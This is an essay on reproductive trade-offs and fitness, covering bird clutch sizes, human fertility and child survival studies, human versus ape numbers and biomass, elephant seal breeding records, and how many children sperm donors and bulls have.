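One reason birds might lay fewer eggs than they could feed is that they breed more than once. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season, but the parents were more likely to die before they could breed again. Suppose a bird that raises four chicks a year has a 60 per cent chance of living to the next season. It will raise an average of 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 chicks over its lifetime. If raising five chicks a year cuts that chance to 45 per cent, the average falls to 5/(1 − 0.45) = 9.1.

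Crowding can also harm offspring in ways that appear only later. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) describes experiments on kestrels and collared flycatchers in which chicks from enlarged broods were less likely to breed, and those that did breed laid smaller clutches in their first year. In a parasitic wasp, crowding hardly affected survival but made the survivors smaller and less fertile.

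Researchers would have missed some of these harms if they had only watched undisturbed nests. *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* compares observations of undisturbed nests with experiments that added chicks. In undisturbed nests, parents with larger clutches survived better than other parents, probably because strong, well-fed birds lay more eggs and also live longer. This hides the harm each egg does to the parents' survival. When experimenters added chicks, parents survived less well. The measured drop in survival was fairly small, and it was greatest in species with small clutches, where one more chick adds the most work.

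Researchers cannot move human babies between families at random, so nearly all the human evidence comes from the kind of comparison that led to the wrong conclusion about birds.

### How many births leave the most surviving children?

Researchers have mostly found no disadvantage to large families among foragers. Gillespie and colleagues cite Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's work on the Ache, where children of more fertile mothers did better, if anything. Among the !Kung, Nicholas Blurton Jones found that children born soon after a sibling were much more likely to die. But later studies that compared whole families, some also among the !Kung, found no link between the number of births and child survival. A short gap is dangerous partly because a mother usually stops breastfeeding when she becomes pregnant again. A woman who starts early can have many children without short gaps. !Kung with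 more brothers and sisters also had more children themselves, perhaps because siblings shared food and looked after one another's children.

The clearest evidence that women can have the most surviving children with fewer births than the maximum comes from the Dogon, who farm in Mali. In 2002 Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie reported that 83 per cent of Dogon women had a number of births that maximised how many of their children lived to the age of ten. *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People* gives ten live births as the most common lifetime number, so the best number must have been around ten. The sample was fairly small, but the researchers followed families forward in time, so they did not have to rely on mothers to remember babies who died long ago.

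The Dogon result is unusual. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of small farming communities and historical populations and found only one in which women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In all the others, each extra birth raised the number of surviving children, although often by less than the previous birth had.

A much larger study, *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012), reached a similar conclusion. It used national surveys from 27 sub-Saharan African countries, covering 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers. On average, 5.9 children lived to age five for every one who died. Each extra birth to a mother lowered her children's odds of survival (the ratio of survivors to deaths) by 14 per cent, after adjusting for her age, height, education, wealth and marital status.

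A cost of 14 per cent sounds large, but it takes many births before the losses outweigh the gains. If the odds of survival fall by a factor *k* with each birth, the number of survivors peaks where

*n* × (1 − *s*(*n*)) = −1 / ln(*k*).

The left side is the number of children a mother can expect to lose. With *k* = 0.86 the right side is 6.6, so another birth increases the number of survivors until she expects to lose between six and seven children, and very few women come close to that.

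For Mali, which had the highest child mortality of the 27 countries, Lawson and colleagues estimated that the best number of births was about 14 for tall, educated and wealthy women in towns, and about 19 for short, uneducated and poor women in the countryside. At most family sizes, more of the better-off women's children survived, but each extra birth reduced their children's odds of survival by a larger proportion. Likewise, an extra birth reduced the odds by 19 per cent in Lesotho but by 11 per cent in Chad, where more children died. A plausible reason is that malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea kill many children in poor places however much care their parents give, so having fewer children there does less to protect each one.

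These optima are extrapolations, because fewer than 5 per cent of the mothers had more than ten births. The true curve probably flattens instead of turning down. Most child deaths happen in the first few years, so by the time a fifteenth child arrives, the eldest are old enough to be fairly safe. The surveys also included only living mothers, so they missed children who died because their mother had died in childbirth.

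An extra child in a Dogon family raised the odds of a child's death by 26 per cent, compared with 16 per cent across the 27 countries (equivalent to the 14 per cent fall in the odds of survival). Lawson and colleagues leave open whether the Dogon really are different or a more careful study found an effect that others missed.

### Do healthier mothers hide the cost?

Women who can have many children may be healthier or richer than others, as with the birds that laid large clutches, and this could hide the harm an extra birth does to children's survival. Adjusting for mothers' height, education, wealth and other circumstances would then increase the apparent harm, but in the African surveys the adjustment reduced it from 16 to 14 per cent. Taller and better-educated women kept more of their children alive but didn't have more births. The surveys could not measure every advantage, such as help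 from a woman's own mother, which might allow her to have more births and lose fewer of her children.

An opposite bias makes large families look more dangerous to children than they are, because a baby's death can lead to another birth, as among the Turkana. To check for this, Lawson and colleagues adjusted for the number of siblings born after each child, since only later births can be a response to its death. The estimated harm to child survival fell from 14 to 10 per cent for each birth. Leaving out deaths in the first month, which parents could do least to prevent, made no difference. Most of the harm therefore seems to be real, though only an experiment could show this for certain.

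Twins are the closest human equivalent to adding a chick to a nest in an experiment. In the African surveys, twins were less likely to survive than other children. Gillespie and colleagues describe an earlier study, also in Finland, which found that having twins increased a mother's fitness only where food was plentiful and reliable. Twins are smaller at birth than other babies and arrive together, so having twins probably does more harm than having one more child two years later would.

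A comparison of actual families leaves out births that would have done harm but never happened. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis*, explain that ovulation and pregnancy depend closely on a woman's body fat and on whether she eats more energy than she uses. A hungry or overworked woman is less likely to conceive, so the babies whose birth would have most endangered the mother or her other children are often never conceived.

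This may explain why women in traditional populations rarely average more than eight births, although the survival figures suggest 14 or more would be best. Lawson and colleagues think the energy needed for pregnancy is a more likely limit than competition between children already born. If they are right, 14 births would be best only for a woman with enough food for 14 pregnancies.

### Grandchildren and inheritance

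Children who survive may still have trouble marrying and raising families if their parents divided a small farm among many heirs. Researchers can check this over several generations with church registers. Gillespie and colleagues used registers from four Finnish parishes to follow 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. The clergy had to keep these records by law, and few people moved away. The period included crop failures, famines and epidemics.

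Women in landless families had an average of 5.9 births and 12.3 grandchildren, while women in landowning families had 7.5 births and 18.2 grandchildren. In both groups, the more births a mother had, the smaller the proportion of her children who survived and had children of their own. Among landowners, the children from large families who became parents had more children than other parents did, which made up for the losses. Among the landless, they did not have more children, and after about seven births each extra birth added fewer grandchildren than the one before.

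The study's equation also implies how many births would give landless women the most grandchildren. The number is about 13 if the proportion of children who became parents did not depend on family size, and about ten if that proportion fell by 2.8 percentage points with each additional birth, as it did in the registers. The estimate of ten is probably too low, because some women had extra births to replace children who had died. For landowners, the peak lies beyond any ordinary number of births. Richer parents could pass on other advantages as well as land, so their higher peak does not show what would have happened to landless families who had more children.

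Borgerhoff Mulder's study of the Kipsigis, who farm and herd in Kenya, gives a lower figure. According to Gillespie and colleagues' summary, women with more than six or seven children who survived to age five gained less in grandchildren, and the effect was strongest in the poorest families. The number of births would be higher, since this figure excludes children who died before age five.

Siblings seem to compete mainly over inheritance. Among herders in East Africa, men with many brothers had fewer children, because families needed livestock to arrange marriages. Having more sisters did women no harm, and in some cases helped them. A land reform in rural Ethiopia allowed a better test than most, because it changed how people obtained land. Men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children in families that inherited their land, but the number of siblings made little difference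 in families that received land from the government. This makes it harder to explain the result by other differences between large and small families.

*Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* also found signs that siblings competed for inheritance or spouses. The eldest son usually inherited there, and many other societies had similar rules. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder argue that parents typically dealt with scarce property this way, by favouring some children instead of having fewer. Parents could not know which children would live, so spare heirs were valuable. Foragers have little property to divide, which helps explain why large families do them so little harm.

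### Smaller families in rich countries

Parents in rich countries often say they have few children to give each one a better start. If this helped the children to have larger families themselves, two well-educated children might eventually leave more descendants than five poorly educated ones. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this idea in 1995 using data on men in New Mexico, collected between 1990 and 1993. Men with fewer children had children with more education and higher incomes, but the researchers found no sign that the men's family sizes maximised their fitness. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues concluded in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002) that people in modern societies have fewer children, and more wealth, than would maximise fitness.

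The best long-run evidence comes from Uppsala, Sweden, where researchers traced the descendants of people born between 1915 and 1929. *Social and biological determinants of reproductive success in Swedish males and females* (2009) reports that both men and women with more children had more grandchildren, with no evidence that children from larger families had fewer children themselves. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013), which uses data on over 10,000 people from the same cohort, reports that people with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less, and that the disadvantage extends to their descendants.

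In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson studied family size, socioeconomic success and reproduction across four generations. According to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder's summary, the descendants of people with small families did better at school, stayed in education longer and earned more, but were hardly more likely to survive or have children. Small families therefore gained wealth and status but left fewer descendants.

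Confounding could also have affected this result. Children may inherit or learn their parents' preference for large families, which would raise the number of grandchildren in large families and hide some of the disadvantage of growing up in one. But the hidden disadvantage would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion. A couple with two children instead of four would have as many grandchildren only if each of the two had twice as many children as each of the four would have had.

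Parents might still be following motives that once increased fitness. Among our ancestors, a well-fed and skilful child was more likely to survive and have a family. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that parents now act as if spending more on each child will always bring benefits, because the job market rewards rare skills with high pay and prestige. In Uppsala, extra schooling brought higher pay but few extra grandchildren.

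### The best number when nearly every child survives

The table below uses the formula for survivors to compare two invented populations. In the first, 5.9 children survive for every one who dies in families of five, and each extra birth lowers the odds of survival by 14 per cent, as in the African surveys. In the second, one child in 300 dies in families of two, which is typical of rich countries, and each extra birth lowers the odds of survival by 19 per cent, as in Lesotho.

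| Births | Survival with high mortality | Surviving children | Survival with low mortality | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 99.7% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 86% | 4.3 | 99.4% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 74% | 7.4 | 98% | 9.8 |
| 15 | 57% | 8.5 | 95% | 14.3 |
| 20 | 38% | 7.6 | 87% | 17.4 |

With high mortality, 15 births leave the most surviving children, but going from ten births to 15 adds only 1.1 survivors. If each birth reduced child survival somewhat more, as among the Dogon, the best number would be lower. With low mortality, the best number is 23, more than the total fecundity rate of about 15 allows. Even if each birth lowered the odds of survival by 28 per cent, the figure for African mothers under 25, the best number would still be 15.

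A woman with five births falls 67 per cent short of 15 births. If one counts surviving children instead, the shortfall is 50 per cent when mortality is high and 65 per cent when it is low.

For populations where many children died, a baseline of 10 to 13 births is reasonable if the Dogon and the landless Finns are typical, though most studies have found no peak that low. Where nearly every child survives, the number of births that leaves the most descendants is close to the most that women can have. The Hutterites are an example, since their population could not have grown so fast if large families had caused many children to die.

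## How do humans compare with other species?

A species can be very common even if most of its members never have young. There are about three chickens for every person, but farmers slaughter most of them for meat before they are old enough to breed. We can therefore infer little from how numerous a species is about how close its members come to their own reproductive maximum, or vice versa.

### How many humans and how many apes?

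In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell claimed that humans are an enormous evolutionary success. He gave a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score of more than 10,000. He showed no calculation, but the claim is easy to check. Cannell assumed that success is the number of copies of a species' genes, which is roughly proportional to the number of animals alive.

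There are about 8.3 billion people. Most of the ape figures in the table below come from State of the Apes' *Apes Overview*. The figures for Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans come from a 2021–2023 Indonesian government survey, reported in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). For eastern gorillas, the table uses a newer, higher estimate from *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*.

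| Species | Number in the wild | Humans per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 300,000–670,000 | 12,000–28,000 |
| Western gorilla | 362,000 | 23,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 100,000 | 83,000 |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000–20,000 | up to 415,000–550,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,700 | 710,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 6,000–11,000 | 750,000–1.4 million |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | 11.6 million |

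Cannell's claim holds for every species in the table. The seven species average about 140,000 animals each, and humans outnumber that average by 4.8 orders of magnitude. Humans outnumber the median species, the bonobo, by about 5.7 orders. Surveyors have covered only 30 per cent of the bonobo's historic range, but the gap would still exceed five orders if there were three times as many bonobos. The ratio of humans to apes falls below 10,000 only if all seven species are combined. Together they number about a million, or one ape for every 8,400 people.

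Part of the gap exists because people have made apes rarer. The number of western chimpanzees, one of four subspecies, fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, mainly through hunting, loss of forest and disease. A measure that compares humans with apes rises when ape numbers fall, even without any human births. But even if every ape species had five times its present numbers, humans would still outnumber the average one by about 12,000 to one.

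Most of the human lead is also recent. About 11,000 years ago there were about 4 million people, according to *Circling the drain*. The population has since grown about 2,000-fold, an average of 0.07 per cent a year. With 29 years between generations, that growth required the average woman who reached adulthood to have only 1.02 daughters who also did, or about 2.04 surviving children instead of the 2 that would have kept the population constant. Humans therefore went from a population fairly ordinary for a large mammal to 8.3 billion with almost no change in how many children the average woman raised, and the women of that period were about as far from their maximum as foragers had been.

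### Weight and other comparison groups

A commenter on Cannell's post suggested total body mass as a better measure of success. Counting individuals favours small animals, since the same land can feed far more mice than elephants. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected counts for 392 species of wild land mammal and used a statistical model to estimate the numbers of 4,413 more. They estimated that wild land mammals weigh 22 million tonnes in total and wild marine mammals 39 million. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and cattle 420 million.

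Humans outnumber cattle by more than five to one, but cattle weigh more in total. Cattle should count in this comparison even though people breed them for food, which the commenter saw as a reason to mostly disregard them. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and being useful to humans has helped cattle do that more than anything their wild ancestors did.

Comparing the species by weight also weakens Cannell's claim. Male western gorillas weigh 145–191 kilograms and females about half as much. If all 362,000 were adults, with equal numbers of each sex, they would weigh about 46,000 tonnes, and humans would weigh about 8,500 times as much. Many gorillas are young and lighter, so the true ratio is probably close to 10,000.

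The human and livestock figures are fairly secure. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cites a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues that large land mammals, including people and livestock, contain about 170 million tonnes of carbon. Carbon makes up about a sixth of a mammal's live weight, so these mammals weigh roughly 1,020 million tonnes, which is close to the 2023 total of 1,042 million for people, livestock and wild land mammals.

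Estimates for wild mammals are less certain. A rival method, which scales up from local population densities, puts the total weight of just 158 species at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that about 85 per cent of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method implies far more animals than most experts accept. Even if that figure is right, people weigh seven times as much as those species combined.

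This dominance is very recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where much of the research took place, says wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes.

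Humans rank lower when the comparison includes smaller animals. The world's roughly 25 billion chickens outnumber people, although at two kilograms each they would weigh only 50 million tonnes. Among wild land mammals, species that weigh less than a kilogram account for over 95 per cent of individuals but only a fifth of the weight, and bats alone make up two-thirds of individuals. Greenspoon and colleagues excluded the house mouse and the two most common rats from their wild mammal total because these animals live so closely with people. These rodents are the mammals most likely to rival humans in number, but nobody has counted them well.

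Entomologists estimate that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.4 million for each person, although together they weigh only about a fifth as much as humanity. Ants are a whole family of insects, so it is fairer to compare humans with a single ant species. Dividing the ants equally among some 15,000 known species would give each over a trillion members, about 160 times the number of humans.

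Non-human great apes are easy to outnumber because they are all rare. There are about 45 million white-tailed deer in the Americas, some 2,600 for every bonobo. On Cannell's scale, with the bonobo as the typical ape, the deer score 3.4 orders of magnitude, but this doesn't show that they have close to as many fawns as they can.

### Birth intervals in apes and foragers

The second comparison starts with how quickly females have young. Orangutans have the longest interval between births of any primate, an average of 7.6 years. Wild chimpanzee mothers usually go five or six years between births if the infant survives, and women in foraging societies three or four. In the 25 years after her first birth, a female could give birth three more times at intervals of 7.6 years, four at 5.5 years, and seven at 3.5 years. Real totals are lower because many females die early and fertility declines with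 age. Women who lived through their fertile years in the five foraging groups discussed earlier averaged 6.2 births.

Humans therefore breed quickly for apes. A common explanation is that forager mothers get help feeding their children. A chimpanzee feeds her infant almost alone and has to wait until it can find its own food before she has another, whereas a woman can have another baby while relatives help to feed the last one.

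A species that reproduces slowly also recovers slowly from losses. In late 2025 a cyclone set off landslides in the Tapanuli orangutans' forest and killed an estimated 58 of them, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). If a third of the 716 animals are breeding females, and each gives birth every 7.6 years, the whole species has about 31 births a year, so the landslides killed as many orangutans as are born in nearly two years.

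But shorter intervals need not lead to more surviving offspring in the long run. Prehistoric women left an average of one grown daughter each over the long run, as do females of any species whose numbers are steady. Where numbers are falling, the average is lower. Western chimpanzees declined by about 6 per cent a year, so with 25 years between generations, a newborn female could expect to leave only about 0.2 daughters. At Europe's present 1.4 births per woman, a newborn girl can expect to have nearly 0.7 daughters.

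### Most seals never breed

Biologists can rarely follow wild animals from birth to death, so records of lifetime reproduction are scarce. One of the largest comes from Año Nuevo in California, where researchers have tagged northern elephant seals every year since 1963. Le Boeuf, Condit and Reiter traced the breeding of 7,735 females in *Lifetime reproductive success of northern elephant seals (Mirounga angustirostris)* (2019).

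Three-quarters of the female elephant seal pups that survived to weaning died before they could breed, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Elephant seal ‘supermoms’ produce most of the population, study finds* (2019). Most of those that bred had one to three pups. The most prolific female lived to 23 and had 17 pups. Only 6 per cent of females had ten or more, but they bore 55 per cent of all the pups.

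The last two percentages are enough for a rough estimate of the average. If the 6 per cent had 12 pups each, they contributed 0.06 × 12 = 0.72 pups for every female in the study. This is 55 per cent of the total, so the average is

0.72 / 0.55 = 1.3 pups.

These mothers may not have averaged 12, as assumed, but they must have averaged between 10 and 17, which puts the overall average between 1.1 and 1.9. The average female therefore falls about 92 per cent short of the record of 17, and at least 89 per cent short. For the hyenas discussed earlier, the shortfall against the most prolific female was 80 per cent.

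Unlike the fertility rates for women, these figures include females that died before they could breed. Dividing 1.3 pups by the quarter of female seals that bred gives about 5.2 pups per breeding female, which is 69 per cent short of the record of 17. Forager women who lived through their fertile years fell 59 per cent short of the modelled maximum of about fifteen births, and European women today fall 91 per cent short. The comparison is rough because the seal maximum is one animal's record, while fifteen births is an average for women under favourable conditions. The human shortfalls would be larger if measured against the most prolific women on record.

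Luck produces much of the inequality among seals. Suppose that every female who started breeding had one pup a year and the same 81 per cent chance of surviving to the next season. The average would be 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3 pups, and 15 per cent of breeding females would have ten or more. The real proportion is about 24 per cent, so this simple kind of chance does not explain the whole pattern. Breeding is especially hard on young mothers because they are still growing while they feed a pup, and those that survive these years grow larger and have larger pups.

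Biologists disagree about how much of the remaining difference is inherited. *Inherent versus random variation in fitness of elephant seals* notes that several recent studies attribute observed variation in reproduction to chance rather than to lasting differences between individuals. If those studies are right, the average female could not have matched the record by behaving differently, because the record-holder's main advantage was her luck in surviving.

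Cannell made a similar point in the discussion under his post, writing that most members of a species typically fail to reproduce and that a species could not evolve if every individual reproduced at the same rate. He is right about the seals, although differences due purely to luck don't contribute to selection. A large gap between the average and the maximum is therefore normal in nature and doesn't by itself show that humans are unusual.

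### Dying young and declining to breed

TekhneMakre replied that humans fail to spread their genes "given the opportunities available to them", often knowingly and by choice. Seals fall short for other reasons. Once a female begins breeding at three or four, she is usually pregnant or nursing for the rest of her life. If the record-holder had started at four and never missed a year, she would have had 20 pups by age 23, so her 17 were 85 per cent of what was possible. An ordinary breeding female breeds in nearly every season available to her, but has few pups because she dies after a few seasons.

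In rich countries, by contrast, early death explains almost none of the shortfall, because nearly all women live through their fertile years. At the modelled pace of one birth every 20 months, Europe's average of 1.4 births per woman takes up only 28 of the 306 months available. Infertility and the lack of a partner explain some of the shortfall, but most of these women could have had another child.

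Humans also differ in how they respond to having more resources. Birds in good condition lay more eggs, and well-nourished forager women have more births. But a commenter on Cannell's post observed that the people most able to choose how many children they have tend to choose fewer. If lack of food or safety were what limited human births, as it is for seals, births should have risen as countries grew richer.

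Other animals also sometimes limit their reproduction. Kestrels that lay fewer eggs than the number of chicks they could feed probably raise more young over a lifetime, but people in Uppsala who had small families left fewer descendants.

The reply is therefore right about what humans do, but it is weaker as evidence that other animals have different motives. A seal cannot choose not to have a pup, because it does not know that mating leads to one. Zoos regularly give female apes contraceptives, and the apes keep mating. Apes can satisfy their urges without reproducing as easily as humans can, but they depend on zookeepers to provide the contraception, while people can arrange it themselves.

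## How many children can a sperm donor have today?

Sperm donation lets a man have children without finding partners or raising them. A Dutch court has accepted that one donor, Jonathan Meijer, had at least 550 children, so he may well have matched Moulay Ismael. Most donors have far fewer, because many countries limit how many families may use one donor and not many women want donor sperm. Most men who apply to a sperm bank never become donors, because they drop out or the bank rejects them.

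### Donors who find recipients themselves

Meijer began donating in 2007. Stichting Donorkind's *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025), a summons from a foundation that represents donor-conceived people, gives his history from his opponents' side. In 2017 it emerged that he had donated to 11 Dutch clinics and had 102 children in the Netherlands alone. Dutch clinics blacklisted him, but he kept donating abroad and through private arrangements. The figure of 550 is his own count. The summons also includes an unexplained estimate of 3,000.

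The women who agreed to use his sperm had not agreed to share a donor with hundreds of other families. One mother found him in 2010 on a website where he advertised under the name Maarten. He wrote to her that he had two donor children, and when they met he said he wanted to help five families. The Dutch guideline at the time of his trial was 25 children in 12 families, according to DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* (2023). In April 2023 the court in The Hague ruled that he had misled parents and banned him from donating to new ones. It threatened a fine of up to €100,000 for each breach, DW reported a year later. The foundation says he still donates to families who ask him.

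A similar case came to light in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *We have to stop this man*, reports that a 43-year-old from the Groningen region has at least 121 children and is still donating, mostly to women he approaches online. The count comes from a group of mothers in touch with the same foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *Dutch sperm donor with over 100 children may have fathered Belgian kids* (2026), so it misses any family outside the group. He told one of the mothers that he had also helped six families in Belgium. The mothers say he lies about how many children he has and hints that he will break off contact when they press him. In 2019 he sat on a government commission that evaluated the Dutch donor law.

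*The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100* (Stadtmauer, 2026) adds Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, with about 100 children. This figure is also self-reported.

### Donors at commercial sperm banks

The most thorough count of a sperm-bank donor's children is for a Danish man known as Kjeld, or Donor 7069. He started donating to the European Sperm Bank in Copenhagen as a student in 2005, and the bank supplied his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries until 2023. Reporters from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked health authorities in almost 20 countries for records. *Donor 7069* (EBU, 2025) counts at least 197 children. Clinics in Denmark (99), Belgium (53), Spain (35) and Germany (2) account for 189 of them. Greek authorities refused to give figures, although seven clinics there had received his sperm. Later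 reporting raised the total to at least 211 (Westmark, 2026, *Denmark admits failures in sperm bank inspections*). DW reports that the bank has not disclosed its own figure.

The bank sold Kjeld's sperm for around 17 years. Euronews (2025) says he donated for that long, but frozen sperm keeps for decades, so he may have stopped donating much earlier.

Here too the recipients had agreed to a donor but often did not know how many other families there were. A French mother who had treatment in Belgium told the reporters that nobody had told her this. Belgium allows six women per donor, but 38 had children with Kjeld's sperm there. Sarah Norcross, who directs a British fertility charity, says in PET's *Nearly 200 children born from sperm of donor with cancer causing mutation* that many donors and recipients do not know that clinics in many countries can legally use the same man's sperm.

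The charity's headline refers to a harmful variant of the gene TP53 in up to 20 per cent of Kjeld's sperm. European Sperm Bank's *Information regarding the TP53 case* explains that screening missed the variant because it is absent from the rest of his body. At 20 per cent, about 42 of the 211 children would carry it. Doctors found it in 23 of the first 67 children they knew of, or 34 per cent, a higher share probably because sick children came to their attention sooner. Children who inherit the variant have up to a 90 per cent chance of developing cancer during their lives, and some have already died. A count of births therefore overstates how many of his children will grow up and have children of their own.

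In 2026 Belgium's medicines agency reported another donor with a probably harmful variant, this time in the gene COL3A1. He has 53 children in 39 Belgian families, according to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026). The Danish company Cryos had sent his sperm to 24 countries, so his worldwide total may be several times higher.

### Doctors who used their own sperm

Some fertility doctors and scientists had many children without their patients' knowledge. Bertold Wiesner, a physiologist, ran a London clinic with his wife, the doctor Mary Barton, from the 1940s to the 1960s. DNA tests in 2007 on 18 people whose mothers had conceived there showed that he was the father of 12 of them. The same share of the roughly 1,500 children the clinic helped to produce would be 1,000, but even if the 18 were typical, the result is compatible with a true share of about 41 to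 87 per cent. David Gollancz, one of Wiesner's sons, estimated 300 to 600 children from the number of donations Wiesner was likely to have made. Barton destroyed the records, so nobody can check either number. In a 1945 article, she, Wiesner and a colleague had mentioned a limit of 100 children per donor, which *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* (Dijksterhuis, ten Oever and colleagues, 2025) cites as an early and arbitrary limit.

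Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, inseminated patients with his own sperm in the 1970s and 1980s while telling them it came from medical trainees. His children found one another through consumer DNA tests, which had identified more than 90 of them by 2022, and there are probably others who have never taken a test. Indiana had no law against what he did, and he pleaded guilty in 2017 only to obstructing justice by lying to investigators.

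### How many children one donor's sperm could produce

An applicant to a sperm bank may have to give a semen sample, answer questions about his health, attend interviews and have a medical examination. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* cites a study of 11,712 men who applied to Cryos in Denmark and the United States. Only 4 per cent became donors, but more than half withdrew or stopped responding, so the acceptance rate among those who persisted was 8 per cent or more. Women who apply to donate eggs face similar odds. Pacey, Lassen and colleagues (2026) report in *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* that 2.5 per cent of applicants succeeded.

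Semen quality rules out most men who give a sample. Freezing kills many sperm, so banks want much higher counts than a man needs to have children with a partner. In *Associations of Lifestyle Factors with Cadmium and Nickel in Seminal Fluid*, 15 of 134 potential donors (11.2 per cent) passed the initial semen analysis. Banks may also set rules that have little to do with fertility. *A longitudinal study of semen quality among Chinese sperm donor candidates* describes a bank that required men to be at least 168 centimetres tall and to have attended college.

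Now suppose that a bank accepts a man and no caps apply. Assume that he donates twice a week for 50 weeks a year, that each donation fills five vials, that every vial finds a buyer, and that 12 per cent of inseminations lead to a birth, with one vial for each. He would then have

100 × 5 × 0.12 = 60 children a year,

or 600 in ten years. If he donated only once a week, filled three vials each time and had a 10 per cent success rate, the ten-year total would be 150. With three donations a week, eight vials and a 15 per cent success rate, it would be 1,800. Meijer's 550 children in about 16 years come to 34 a year, so his total is well within what one man's sperm can produce.

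The least realistic assumption is that every vial sells. Recipients usually choose a donor from a catalogue and pass over many of the men listed. On the other hand, IVF can use less sperm, because a technician can inject a single sperm into each egg. One vial could then serve several women, and the supply of sperm would hardly limit how many children a donor could have.

### Legal and company limits

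Most caps apply to families, not children. The Belgian women who used Kjeld's sperm averaged 1.4 children each by him, and the COL3A1 donor's Belgian families averaged the same. The table uses this figure to convert family caps into numbers of children. ESHRE, the European professional society for fertility medicine, recommends starting with a limit of 50 families per donor across Europe and gradually lowering it to 15 or fewer, according to B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026).

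| Limit | Families per donor | Children at 1.4 per family |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 6 | 8 |
| Denmark or the Netherlands | 12 | 17 |
| ESHRE's eventual goal | 15 or fewer | 21 or fewer |
| European Sperm Bank, donors for selected markets | 25 worldwide | 35 |
| ESHRE's starting limit | 50 in Europe | 70 |
| European Sperm Bank, most donors | 75 worldwide | 105 |

Cryos told the EBU's reporters that it had no worldwide limit. National limits do little to restrain a donor whose sperm crosses borders, because each country counts only its own families. If 14 countries each allowed 12 families, one man could legally have 168 families and about 235 children, more than the known total for Kjeld.

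Clinics and banks have also broken the limits often. The European Sperm Bank reported 81 cases in which donors exceeded the Danish maximum. Westmark adds that only three of 373 inspection reports on Danish sperm banks since 2013 clearly recorded a spot check of donor limits. Belgium has found 121 breaches of its six-women rule. In the Netherlands, where national registration began only in April 2025, older records revealed 85 donors with more than 25 children each, some of whom had donated at several clinics. Dijksterhuis and colleagues also cite a television report that one clinic had for years deliberately allowed 25 families per donor instead of 25 children. Dutch clinics had often used men's sperm more times, or for longer, than the men had agreed to, so some prolific donors did not intend to have so many children.

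Caps do not apply to private donation in the Netherlands. Willows (2026) reports in *Risk Assessment* that informal donation is growing.

Recipients can pay more to limit the number of half-siblings their children will have. At the European Sperm Bank, ten straws of sperm from a donor reserved for one family start at €39,000, compared with just over €6,000 without a family limit. A bank that reserves a donor for one family has to recover the whole cost of recruiting him from that family, so the price difference reflects more than recipients' dislike of sharing a donor.

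### The limit set by demand

The number of women who want donor sperm limits the average donor much more than his body does. If the numbers are roughly steady from year to year,

average children per donor = births from donor sperm per year / new donors per year.

Britain's fertility regulator recorded about 2,800 births from donor sperm in 2019, and roughly 700 new sperm donors registered each year around that time. That is an average of about 4 children per donor. This average counts only children from British clinics, and many of the donors are foreigners who also have children elsewhere. *Danish sperm donors and the ethics of donation and selection* notes that British clinics import Danish sperm because they are short of British donors.

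If ten times as many men became donors and demand stayed the same, the average number of children per donor would fall to 0.4. With a hundred times as many donors, it would fall to 0.04, and most donors would have no children. More choice and lower prices might attract some extra recipients, but most women who want a child already have a man to have one with. A new donor therefore mostly takes recipients from other donors.

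If 700 new donors a year each had 550 children, they would account for 385,000 births a year, more than half of all births in Britain. Meijer could have that many children because hardly any other donors do.

### Dairy bulls

In cattle breeding, demand is not a limit, because dairy cows have to calve regularly to keep producing milk and farmers choose the fathers from a catalogue. Toystory, a Holstein bull who died in 2014, produced about 2.4 million doses of semen and an estimated 500,000 offspring in some 50 countries. He had about 900 times as many offspring as Meijer, and produced about five doses for each calf. Bulls also have a physical advantage, since one ejaculate contains billions of sperm and fills several hundred doses, compared with the five estimated above for a man.

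Artificial insemination concentrates fatherhood in a few bulls but does not raise the average number of calves per bull, because a cow still has only about one calf a year. Farmers send most male calves to slaughter before they can breed.

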